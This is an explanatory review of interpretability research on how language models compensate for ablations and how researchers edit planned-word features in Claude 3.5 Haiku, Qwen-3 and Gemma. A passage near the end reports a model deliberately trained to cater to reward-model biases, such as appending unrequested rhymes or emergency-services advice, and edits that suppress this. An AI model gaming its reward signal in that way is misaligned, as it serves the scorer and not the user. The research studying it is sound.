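The researchers measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while everything else stays the same. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the information they used from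 the original output.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the logit than before, and several later MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. The compensation was also systematic, with the direct effect accounting for 92 percent of its variance at layer 23.

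In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup components in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so dropout can't be the explanation in that model.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads rather than whole layers in several model families. They used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, though newer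 work disputes this.

### Backups, opposition and rescaling

The best-studied backup heads are those GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help copy "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. "Mary" had led "John" by 2.57 logits, and the lead changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

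Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply one does so. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. This idea is supported by their finding that backup heads began copying names when given the hidden state that the name movers normally read. They also mention evidence against it, since some common types of head don't seem to have backups. If rhyming works this way, deleting the plan to write "night" would not be enough to prevent a rhyme, because another component could choose one as long as the hidden state still signals that a rhyme is due.

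Repair can also happen without another component replacing the removed one. Some MLP neurons regularly counteract what earlier components wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one that depends on it adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Ablating the first may also stop the second from contributing, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x.

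A few neurons can do much of the compensating. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect on over 40 percent of the tokens where that effect was largest. But the neurons involved vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so deleting a fixed list of neurons would not prevent the repair.

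The third mechanism is layer normalisation. Before the output step, the model divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, because components that favour the same word tend to point in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, ℓ is the original logit and d is the head's direct effect, then with no other component responding

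change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)ℓ − (S/S′)d.

If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, a drop of less than half the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that this figure is rough.

The three mechanisms can act together. Suppose a model is about to write "night" with a logit of 10, and one head that carries the rhyme supplies 2 of those 10. The numbers are invented:

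| Contribution to the logit of "night" | Before | After removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme head | +2.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Opposing MLP | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| After normalisation, which now enlarges the state by 3 percent | 10.0 | 9.6 |

Removing the head lowers the logit for "night" by 0.4, a fifth of the 2.0 that the head contributed directly. If later layers compensated slightly more, the logit would not fall at all, and a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the head did nothing. Researchers therefore need the direct contribution to tell whether the head carried the rhyme, and the net fall to tell whether removing it stops the model from writing "night". Since the net fall is only 0.4, the edit has probably failed to stop it.

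### Compensation that exists before the damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposing components already act in the intact model and have less to oppose after an ablation, rather than reacting to damage as the word "repair" suggests.

They had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. The statements came in pairs that differed in one asserted fact, so Ahmad and colleagues could set the core neurons to any value on the line through their values for the two versions. They call this setting the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their natural value, at 0 they are halfway between the two versions, and at −1 they take the value from the opposite statement. The researchers then measured how much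 each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed would have shown a flat stretch followed by a rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that was checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because the experiment replaced the core neurons' values with those from a matched statement, which does not necessarily reduce the hidden state's norm.

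Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe backups as dormant. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement that examines one component at a time in the intact model. The two accounts are compatible because a component can be dormant in the intact model and still follow a straight line. For example, if a = 0.7 and γ = −0.7, the component contributes nothing at the natural dose and 0.7 at a dose of 0. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten name-related heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

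To find dormant backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known components and rank every other head by how much its own ablation effect has grown. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the documented backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. A researcher trying to remove a plan might have to repeat this search, much as INLP trains a new classifier after each round of erasure. The weights can help somewhat to narrow the search. Ahmad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the strength of a component's response and how well its input weights matched the core neurons' output.

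Their dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Setting it to zero puts it four times as far from the midpoint of 4 as an ordinary false statement does, so the ablation sends an extreme "false" signal instead of removing the distinction.

These experiments mostly concern the score of a single next word. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also repair internal features, and Ahmad and colleagues don't know whether their result holds when a model generates longer text. A model could also recover its plan for a whole line from unedited parts of the cache.

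### Why small edits can vanish

Later layers also counteract what an edit adds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open model families and found that in all but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, mostly early in the network.

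For a small edit Δ along certain directions, the next layer's response is approximately kΔ, so (1 + k)Δ remains. Patrawala and colleagues estimated k for the strongest directions in a layer's output. Where the correction was active, the values clustered near −1, at which the next layer cancels the edit, and near 0.5, at which it enlarges the edit by half. By the same approximation, if a researcher subtracts Δ along a direction with k = −1, the next layer adds Δ back. This is another reason to project a direction out at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did with the derail direction.

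Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections could explain why researchers sometimes have to steer at up to ten times a feature's normal maximum. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but they have not tested either idea. Researchers looking for rhyme plans often edit hidden states at line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks were among the most heavily corrected tokens, averaging 12.4 corrections each, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

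Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that later layers in two small models absorb perturbations to the hidden states for facts if the perturbations are below a certain size. The threshold is about 1.2 times the distance between the hidden states for two contrasting facts, such as the capitals of France and Germany. Smaller perturbations disappeared within one or two layers, with 81 percent absorption in Llama 3.2 1B and 92 percent in Gemma 2 2B. These are one author's figures, and 81 percent is hard to reconcile with Jacopin's description of the perturbations as "fully absorbed". Jacopin found no such threshold for edits to rhyme features, so it may not apply to plans. Still, a weak steering vector that changes nothing is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, so researchers need to test a range of strengths.

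### Edits that act through an unused pathway

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Activation patching can cause the opposite error, which is to credit a direction with behaviour it does not normally control. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a chosen direction can make a model behave as if some feature had changed, when the patch has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

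A network with three hidden numbers (a, b, c) is enough to show the effect. For an input x of 1 or −1, it sets a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and outputs c + 2b. The output comes from c alone because b is always zero and the network never uses a, though changing b would strongly affect the output.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (−1, 0, −1) for x = −1. Copying the component along v from the second state into the first gives (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The output flips as if x had changed. A probe along v also recovers x perfectly, because a equals x. But c, the number the network normally uses, is still 1.

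Projection can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along v leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5, −1). Both states produce an output of 0, so the edit appears to have erased x even though c still carries it. If c held a plan, the edit would impair the behaviour but leave the plan in place, and any other component that read c could act on it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The three-number network shows that illusions are possible, so the dispute is about how to recognise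 them and how common they are. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, but ask what additional evidence it needs.

The problem gets worse when edits can be nonlinear. To test whether a model implements some algorithm, researchers can learn an alignment map, which translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. They swap one variable between two inputs, translate the result back into a hidden state, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment on the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100 percent accuracy on this test in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

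An unrestricted nonlinear map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't, because different inputs generally produce different hidden states. A sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the state and return whichever state gives the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Linear methods, however, can miss information that a model uses nonlinearly, as the work on erasure showed.

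### Checking for both errors

Researchers can test whether the model has rebuilt what an edit removed by training new probes at each later layer with the edit active. If these probes can detect the plan again, the edit may only have delayed its appearance.

Researchers can detect self-repair by freezing later components at their values from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backup heads, the lead of "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply. In the invented "night" example, the logit would fall by 2.0 with everything else frozen but by only 0.4 without freezing, so self-repair would restore 1.6. But freezing everything can hide other effects. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because they act through later layers. Freezing particular components and comparing the results is therefore more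 informative. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation factor, avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching, which changes a component's influence only along chosen routes. The experiments on Claude's J-space use a related clamp to keep removed content from re-entering it.

Researchers need to compare edited activations with natural ones to detect an unused pathway. In the three-number network, b is 0 for every natural input and −1 after the patch, so recording its normal range would reveal the problem. Patching each part of the direction separately would also reveal it, because patching only a or only b leaves the output at 1, whereas patching only c flips it. For nonlinear maps, a network with random weights is a useful control. If the same method finds an equally convincing plan there, its success in the trained model is not evidence of planning.

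## Switching off planned-word features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3

When an edit removes a fact from a model, later layers may restore it. A model that loses a plan can recover differently, by making a new plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic suppressed the word Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to use at the end of a line of verse, and the model wrote a new line that ended in another rhyme.

### Finding "rabbit" at the line break

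In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected Haiku to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the mechanism they expected, in which two parallel paths meet at the last word, one ensuring that it makes sense and the other that it rhymes.

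The researchers used the cross-layer transcoder from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, whereas each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers replaced the MLPs with these features, kept the original attention patterns, and added an error term for whatever the features failed to reproduce. In this replacement model, they could calculate how much each feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.

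They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" and found important contributions from the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features active on "it", the end of "grab it", activated features for words with a similar sound. Those similar-sound features activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which contributed to features at the end of the second line that raised the score of "rabbit".

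None of these features existed only for planning. A "green" feature that served as a plan in another poem also fired on the word "green" in many other kinds of text, even when misspelled. Maar and colleagues describe something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where a feature for words that rhyme with "night" fires on such words and also on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not on the one after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A feature therefore counts as part of a plan because of where it fires and what it causes, so a researcher could not tell from a list of labeled features which ones to remove.

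### One rhyme in place of another

The calculation describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it by editing Haiku itself. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is a stronger change than setting it to zero. They treat changes in Haiku's output as their best evidence because their editing method holds some internal activations fixed, which guarantees part of the internal result.

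When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a new line ending in "habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Without them, Haiku used a transition that suited "habit". When the researchers injected the "green" feature instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These results meet both conditions for planning, because the features at the line break determined the last word and shaped the words before it.

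The researchers also tried the edit at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while boosting "green". The edit changed the last word only when made at the line break, the only place where the planning features were active. Whether open models keep a rhyme plan at the same position is disputed.

When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The cases are presumably the 50 combinations of a poem and a word, since 70 percent of 25 is not a whole number. This figure measures how often the researchers could insert a plan, not how often they could remove one. The criterion may also have been a little loose, since one of the lines printed among the successes ends in "hare". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the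 other half, either Haiku had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

Suppressing "rabbit" did not stop Haiku from planning. The cache still contained "it", the word Haiku had to rhyme with, and "habit" was already active as a candidate, so the edit mainly determined whether Haiku chose "rabbit" or "habit". The later experiment on Claude's J-space likewise replaced a planned "fight" with "light".

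### Choosing an article in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest tasks, the model has to pick a short word that agrees with the word after it, such as "an" before "accountant", which requires looking only one word beyond the next.

In the table, recall is the share of cases requiring a form in which the model chose it.

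| Choice | Example | Number of examples | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is *an* accountant | 458 | "an": 0 in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there *is* 1 | 360 | "is": just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es *el* pulpo (the sea animal with eight tentacles is the octopus) | 411 | "la": never above 0.6 |

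On the counting task, the small models worked out the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog". They lacked the step that uses the upcoming number to choose the verb.

To find the plans, Hanna and Ameisen searched the last token of each prompt for active features that raised the score of the planned word or of its beginning. They also included features if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly. They set these features to zero where a model chose the right article and multiplied them by five where it chose the wrong one. Zeroing made the right article less likely and boosting made it more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article without intervention.

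Both edits had almost all of their effect when the right article was "an" and changed little when it was "a". The counting task showed the same pattern, with effects only when the right verb was "is".

The likely reason is that the model defaults to "a", since it is far more common in English than "an". A plan to write "accountant" has to override that default, so when an edit deletes the plan, the model falls back on "a". In this case the edit impaired planning, in the sense that the model could no longer fit the article to the noun. When an edit deletes a plan to write "teacher", the model still writes "a", so the article can't show whether the plan was removed.

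A model can still write its planned noun after a wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this separately, without editing the features, by giving the models the wrong article and letting them continue. The best models wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 percent of cases. On the counting task, small models almost always gave the right number after the wrong verb. The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate because they tended to change the number to suit the verb, often writing "1" after "is". In those models, one written word could alter what came next without any edit to the hidden states before it.

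As a control, the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token, and this had little effect. That supports the reading that the original edited features carried a plan, because it rules out that editing any handful of features would have the same effect. However, the control matched only the number of edited features, not the size of the change.

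The other control tests whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, which would not count as planning. This could happen if the vector that the feature adds to the hidden state points partly towards "an". Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while freezing all other features, so that the edited ones could act only directly. Zeroing the features then did less harm than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the normal effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

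A model might still choose "an" only because it treats "an accountant" as a single long word and is starting that word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also plan. They also found that boosting the noun features in ordinary stories often produced the noun but seldom "a" or "an" before it. The noun seems to influence the article only when the sentence already calls for one.

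### Couplets in Qwen-3

A rhyming couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked the smaller models to complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

The researchers could trace how the larger models produced the rhyme. The model starts the second line with little planning. At the end of the first line, it represents the rhyme sound, and features that mark the end of a line of verse are also active. Near the end of the second line, another group of features becomes active, which normally fires two to four tokens before a line break. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound forward. Qwen-3 therefore stores a single sound in its cache and retrieves it near the end of the second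 line.

To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the original sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the sound features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. This is a fairly strong effect, since these models rhyme correctly only about 60 percent of the time without any edit, and it satisfies the condition for forward planning.

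Backward planning was harder to establish. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling from the unedited model did. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each original line and each steered line and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

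They also had the model complete the steered beginnings without steering. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent from the original beginnings. This could mean that the original words suited the original rhyme better, but the researchers had selected couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, which inflates the second figure. The larger models often identified a rhyme early but did little to write towards it. When Haiku's last word changed from "rabbit" to "habit", the wording that led up to it changed too, and Qwen-3 showed nothing as clear.

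While checking this account of the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen also made edits that came closer to stopping the behaviour. They left the rhyme sound alone and reversed the features that mark the end of the first line, multiplying them by −5. In all but the smallest model, rhyming accuracy fell below 20 percent on couplets that the models had all completed correctly before. Reversing the features that fire near the end of the second line had a similar effect. The text stayed fluent, so the edits had not simply broken the models.

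A narrower edit caused a smaller drop in accuracy. It made the five attention heads that seemed most involved in retrieving the rhyme attend to the start of the text instead of the end of the first line. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than after the feature edits but still far below 100 percent, so other heads or routes probably retrieved the rhyme as well. In the opposite experiment, boosting the near-end features made models rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

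Unlike when "habit" replaced "rabbit", the model often failed to rhyme at all, but the most natural explanation is that the edits stopped it from retrieving the rhyme sound. By the time of the edit near the end of the second line, the model had stored the rhyme in the first line's cache, where it was still available to later tokens. The experiment does not show that this information was erased, and fluent text is only partial evidence that the model's other abilities were intact.

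### Planned words in prose

Some couplets in the 14B model did involve a plan for a specific word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so it might have helped to produce the whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features to three, five or seven times their value while models continued the openings of simple children's stories. There was probably no strong plan in these stories before the boost.

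Without steering, one story continued with a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it. When the researchers boosted "night", she saw a cat "in the night". Steering towards "dream" led to phrases such as "a recurring dream". The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the word, whether it was coherent, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to fit. Larger models were better at producing the word and adapting the text, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only 10 percent of cases. Too much steering made a model repeat the word or put it where it made no sense.

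A Claude model judged coherence, and it agreed with human labels on 80 percent of a sample. The researchers judged the adaptation themselves. They suspect that models plan for some words by favouring common phrases that end in them, which would explain why "in the night" appears so readily. That would be a plan of two or three words, but it shows that steering can create a short plan where there was none, as well as weaken planning.

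A model can appear to plan over a longer stretch of prose when it does not. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.6 and 0.7. They replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, fewer than 10 percent of the stories then featured the second animal, and in most the original animal did not change.

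Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models were planning here, partly because the text before the animal rarely depended on which animal it was. For example, "small, curious" could describe almost any animal. But they point out that if several representations helped determine the animal, an edit would have to reach all of them to change it. Their edit covered every layer but only one token, so copies at other tokens could have preserved the original choice of animal.

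### A test for planning in computer code

To count how often a model plans, researchers need a test they can apply to any text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders, but they break activations into features and rebuild the same activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input.

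Suppose a model is about to write one token and will write a later token, y, further on. Let w be the vector that a feature adds to the hidden state. The feature counts as part of a plan for y if it passes two tests:

1. The output step turns w into a score for every token, and y is among the highest-scoring tokens.
2. The researcher subtracts αw from the hidden state at an earlier position and lets the model write on. The next token changes, at least one token between it and y changes, and y disappears from the text.

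The model is improvising if a feature passes the first test but affects y only immediately before the model writes it. Nainani and colleagues record the result as inconclusive if the edited text is nonsense or if y already appeared in the prompt.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests) answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both tests. Features for sounds combined at the last moment with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab", to favour "habit". A model can therefore write an acceptable couplet without the kind of plan found in Haiku, so a good rhyme after an edit does not prove that the edit failed to remove a plan.

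The researchers next took 60 short Python exercises that the same model solved correctly. They could classify 24 of them, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The 13 exercises with planning are slightly more than half of those classified, but 22 percent of all 60. Planning and improvisation occurred in similar exercises and even at neighbouring tokens within one program.

Removing a plan changed the programs in different ways. In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second element and wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature for the "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, before the comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket after `marks` and left out the instruction to use the second element, so the program failed the exercise.

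In another exercise, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Without edits, it planned to call `sort`. With "sort" suppressed, it wrote a loop that looked for the largest single digit, which is a coherent program for a different problem. The model without instruction tuning had made the same mistake unedited, so this alternative was probably already available before the suppression, much as "habit" was available to Haiku.

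In a third exercise, the program had to compute the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in triangular pyramids. The unedited model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Suppressing a planned token made it switch to a recursive rule that gave wrong answers. The version without instruction tuning had two competing plans, one for a token in the right formula and one for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. It normally followed the wrong plan, but when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, it followed the other and answered correctly. Deleting a plan can thus improve a model's performance on a task, so an unchanged or improved score doesn't show that the edit failed to remove the plan.

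Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. The untuned model also planned in many cases, so the researchers conclude that instruction tuning did not create planning but improved how the model chooses among plans. The samples are small, and they include only exercises that the tuned version could solve.

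The test has two weaknesses. First, it requires the intermediate tokens to change, but doesn't require the original tokens to have been preparing for y. Edits like the steering in Qwen-3 could therefore pass, even though the steered couplets changed in the middle and at the end without preparing for their new rhyme. Second, strong suppression can push a model outside its normal range. In one case, the model produced a string of stray quotation marks instead of continuing the program. Nainani and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an edit switched off the plan or just disrupted the model, and they leave these cases out of their counts.

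### What a list of features leaves out

All of these experiments removed only what the researchers' features could describe. For an ordinary transcoder, the gap is easy to write down. The output of an MLP is

W_dec z + b_dec + e,

where the first two terms are the transcoder's approximation and e is the part that it fails to reproduce. When Hanna and Ameisen edit the features, changing z to z′, they add W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output. The result is

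W_dec z′ + b_dec + e.

The edit leaves the error e unchanged, including any part of the plan it contains. It also leaves in place whatever the attention layers added to the hidden state. Zeroing a feature therefore removes less than projecting a direction out of the hidden state, which removes that direction whichever component added it.

An experiment on Chinese suggests that this gap can matter in practice. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences with different measure words and replaced the planning features of each with those of every other. The edits' success rate rose with model size, from 20 percent to 52.2 percent. When they blocked all indirect effects, the edits were only about half as effective, so the plan must have acted partly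 through later features. Yet for many of the measure words, the transcoders had no feature that promoted that word, so the model was using a step missing from the transcoders' dictionary of features.

In Spanish, editing planning features hardly affected the choice between "el" and "la", mainly because the researchers found few features to edit. Those they found often responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender. The models' Spanish was weak, so they may not have been planning, but there were too few features to tell.

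Jacopin found that the available dictionaries for small open models had clear groups of features for rhymes but none for types in computer code or for cooking. He suggests that poetry is common enough in the training data for rhymes to get their own features. Models might still plan in the other two areas, but this method could not locate the plan. Most experiments on planning use rhymes, which may be unusually easy to detect.

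Failure to find a planned-word feature does not always mean that the feature dictionary missed a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) considers that explanation for small open models in which editing features at the line break never changed the rhyme. Patching the hidden states directly, without using features, also found no sign of a plan there, so the dictionary probably did not miss one in those models.

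When alternatives exist, an edit can fail because a feature is missing from the list, even if every listed feature is correct. Suppose "rabbit" has a 60 percent chance of ending a line, "habit" has 25 percent, and rhymes with no listed feature share the other 15 percent. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that suppressing one word leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Suppressing "rabbit" raises "habit" to 62.5 percent and the unlisted rhymes to 37.5 percent. Suppressing both words raises the unlisted rhymes to 100 percent. The line still rhymes, but the researcher has no feature that identifies the word the model is planning.

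Searching again after each removal would help find alternatives that become active only after the preferred one is removed, as it did for the backup heads in GPT-2. It can't find alternatives that the dictionary can't express. To find those, a researcher would need to train probes on the edited states or patch whole hidden states. Such work is also slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one of its circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that their method's failure to find a problem in a model is at most very modest evidence that the model is safe.

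Their paper also includes an edit to something more like a lasting goal, in a model that researchers had trained to cater to the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Inhibiting them cut the probability that the model would follow a finished poem with an extra rhyme about the task from about 48 to 12 percent. In 50 sampled replies to a question about law schools, the share that ended with advice to call the emergency services fell from 42 to 6 percent.

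The named features accounted for much of the behaviour, but not all of it. The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, mostly through pathways that bypassed the bias features. Inhibiting the bias features still changed one answer from "Chocolate" to "vegetables", though the other pathways continued to make chocolate more likely. The bias features received direct input from the features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant, so they would probably have switched on again in the next turn if the researchers had stopped the edit.

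## Locating the rhyme plan in open models

A transcoder can reveal a plan only if it has features that represent that plan. Researchers can avoid this limit by steering or replacing whole hidden states, which is possible in any model with public weights. Three studies from 2026 examined where open models store the rhyme of a couplet. Ma and Rui found one model that, like Haiku, uses a rhyme stored at the line break. Jacopin found no such model, and Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 models they tested plan ahead. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies edited different tokens and defined success differently.

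### Probes and patches at the line break

Ma and Rui gave models prompts such as "A rhyming couplet: She felt a sudden sense of fright," which a model might complete with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They had models complete 1,200 couplets, then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the completions to predict the last word of the second line from a single hidden state. That word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes for the token eight positions ahead did much better at the line break of a couplet than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies.

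The probes also did better there than at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma-3 family, the largest gap between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clear in the largest models (32B and 70B) but not in models of 8B or smaller. Judging by probes alone, the largest model in each family stores a rhyme plan where Haiku does.

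To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines ending in words with similar meanings but different sounds: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Since the meaning hardly changes within a pair, a change in rhyme is unlikely to come from a change in topic. For each pair, they copied the hidden state at one position and layer from one line's run into the other's, for example from "fear" into "fright", and sampled 20 completions. They counted how many of the 100 completions rhymed with the word the copied state came from.

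In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 of 62 produced the new rhyme in 63 percent of completions, with a 95 percent interval from 48 to 78. The interval is wide because completions of the same prompt are not independent, so Ma and Rui based it on the five pairs, whose rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. The results were similar when they patched all layers of a token at once:

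| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word in the lower layers affected the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and patching the line break began to work. A patch at layer 30 changes the rhyme word's keys and values only in the layers above. Since that no longer affects the rhyme, later tokens must be getting the rhyme information from somewhere else, and by then the line break has its own copy. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching the rhyme word kept working in the upper layers too.

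The prompts in these experiments included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Patching the hidden states at those words at every layer never produced the new rhyme. The models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the first line when it is needed, rather than passing it along from word to word.

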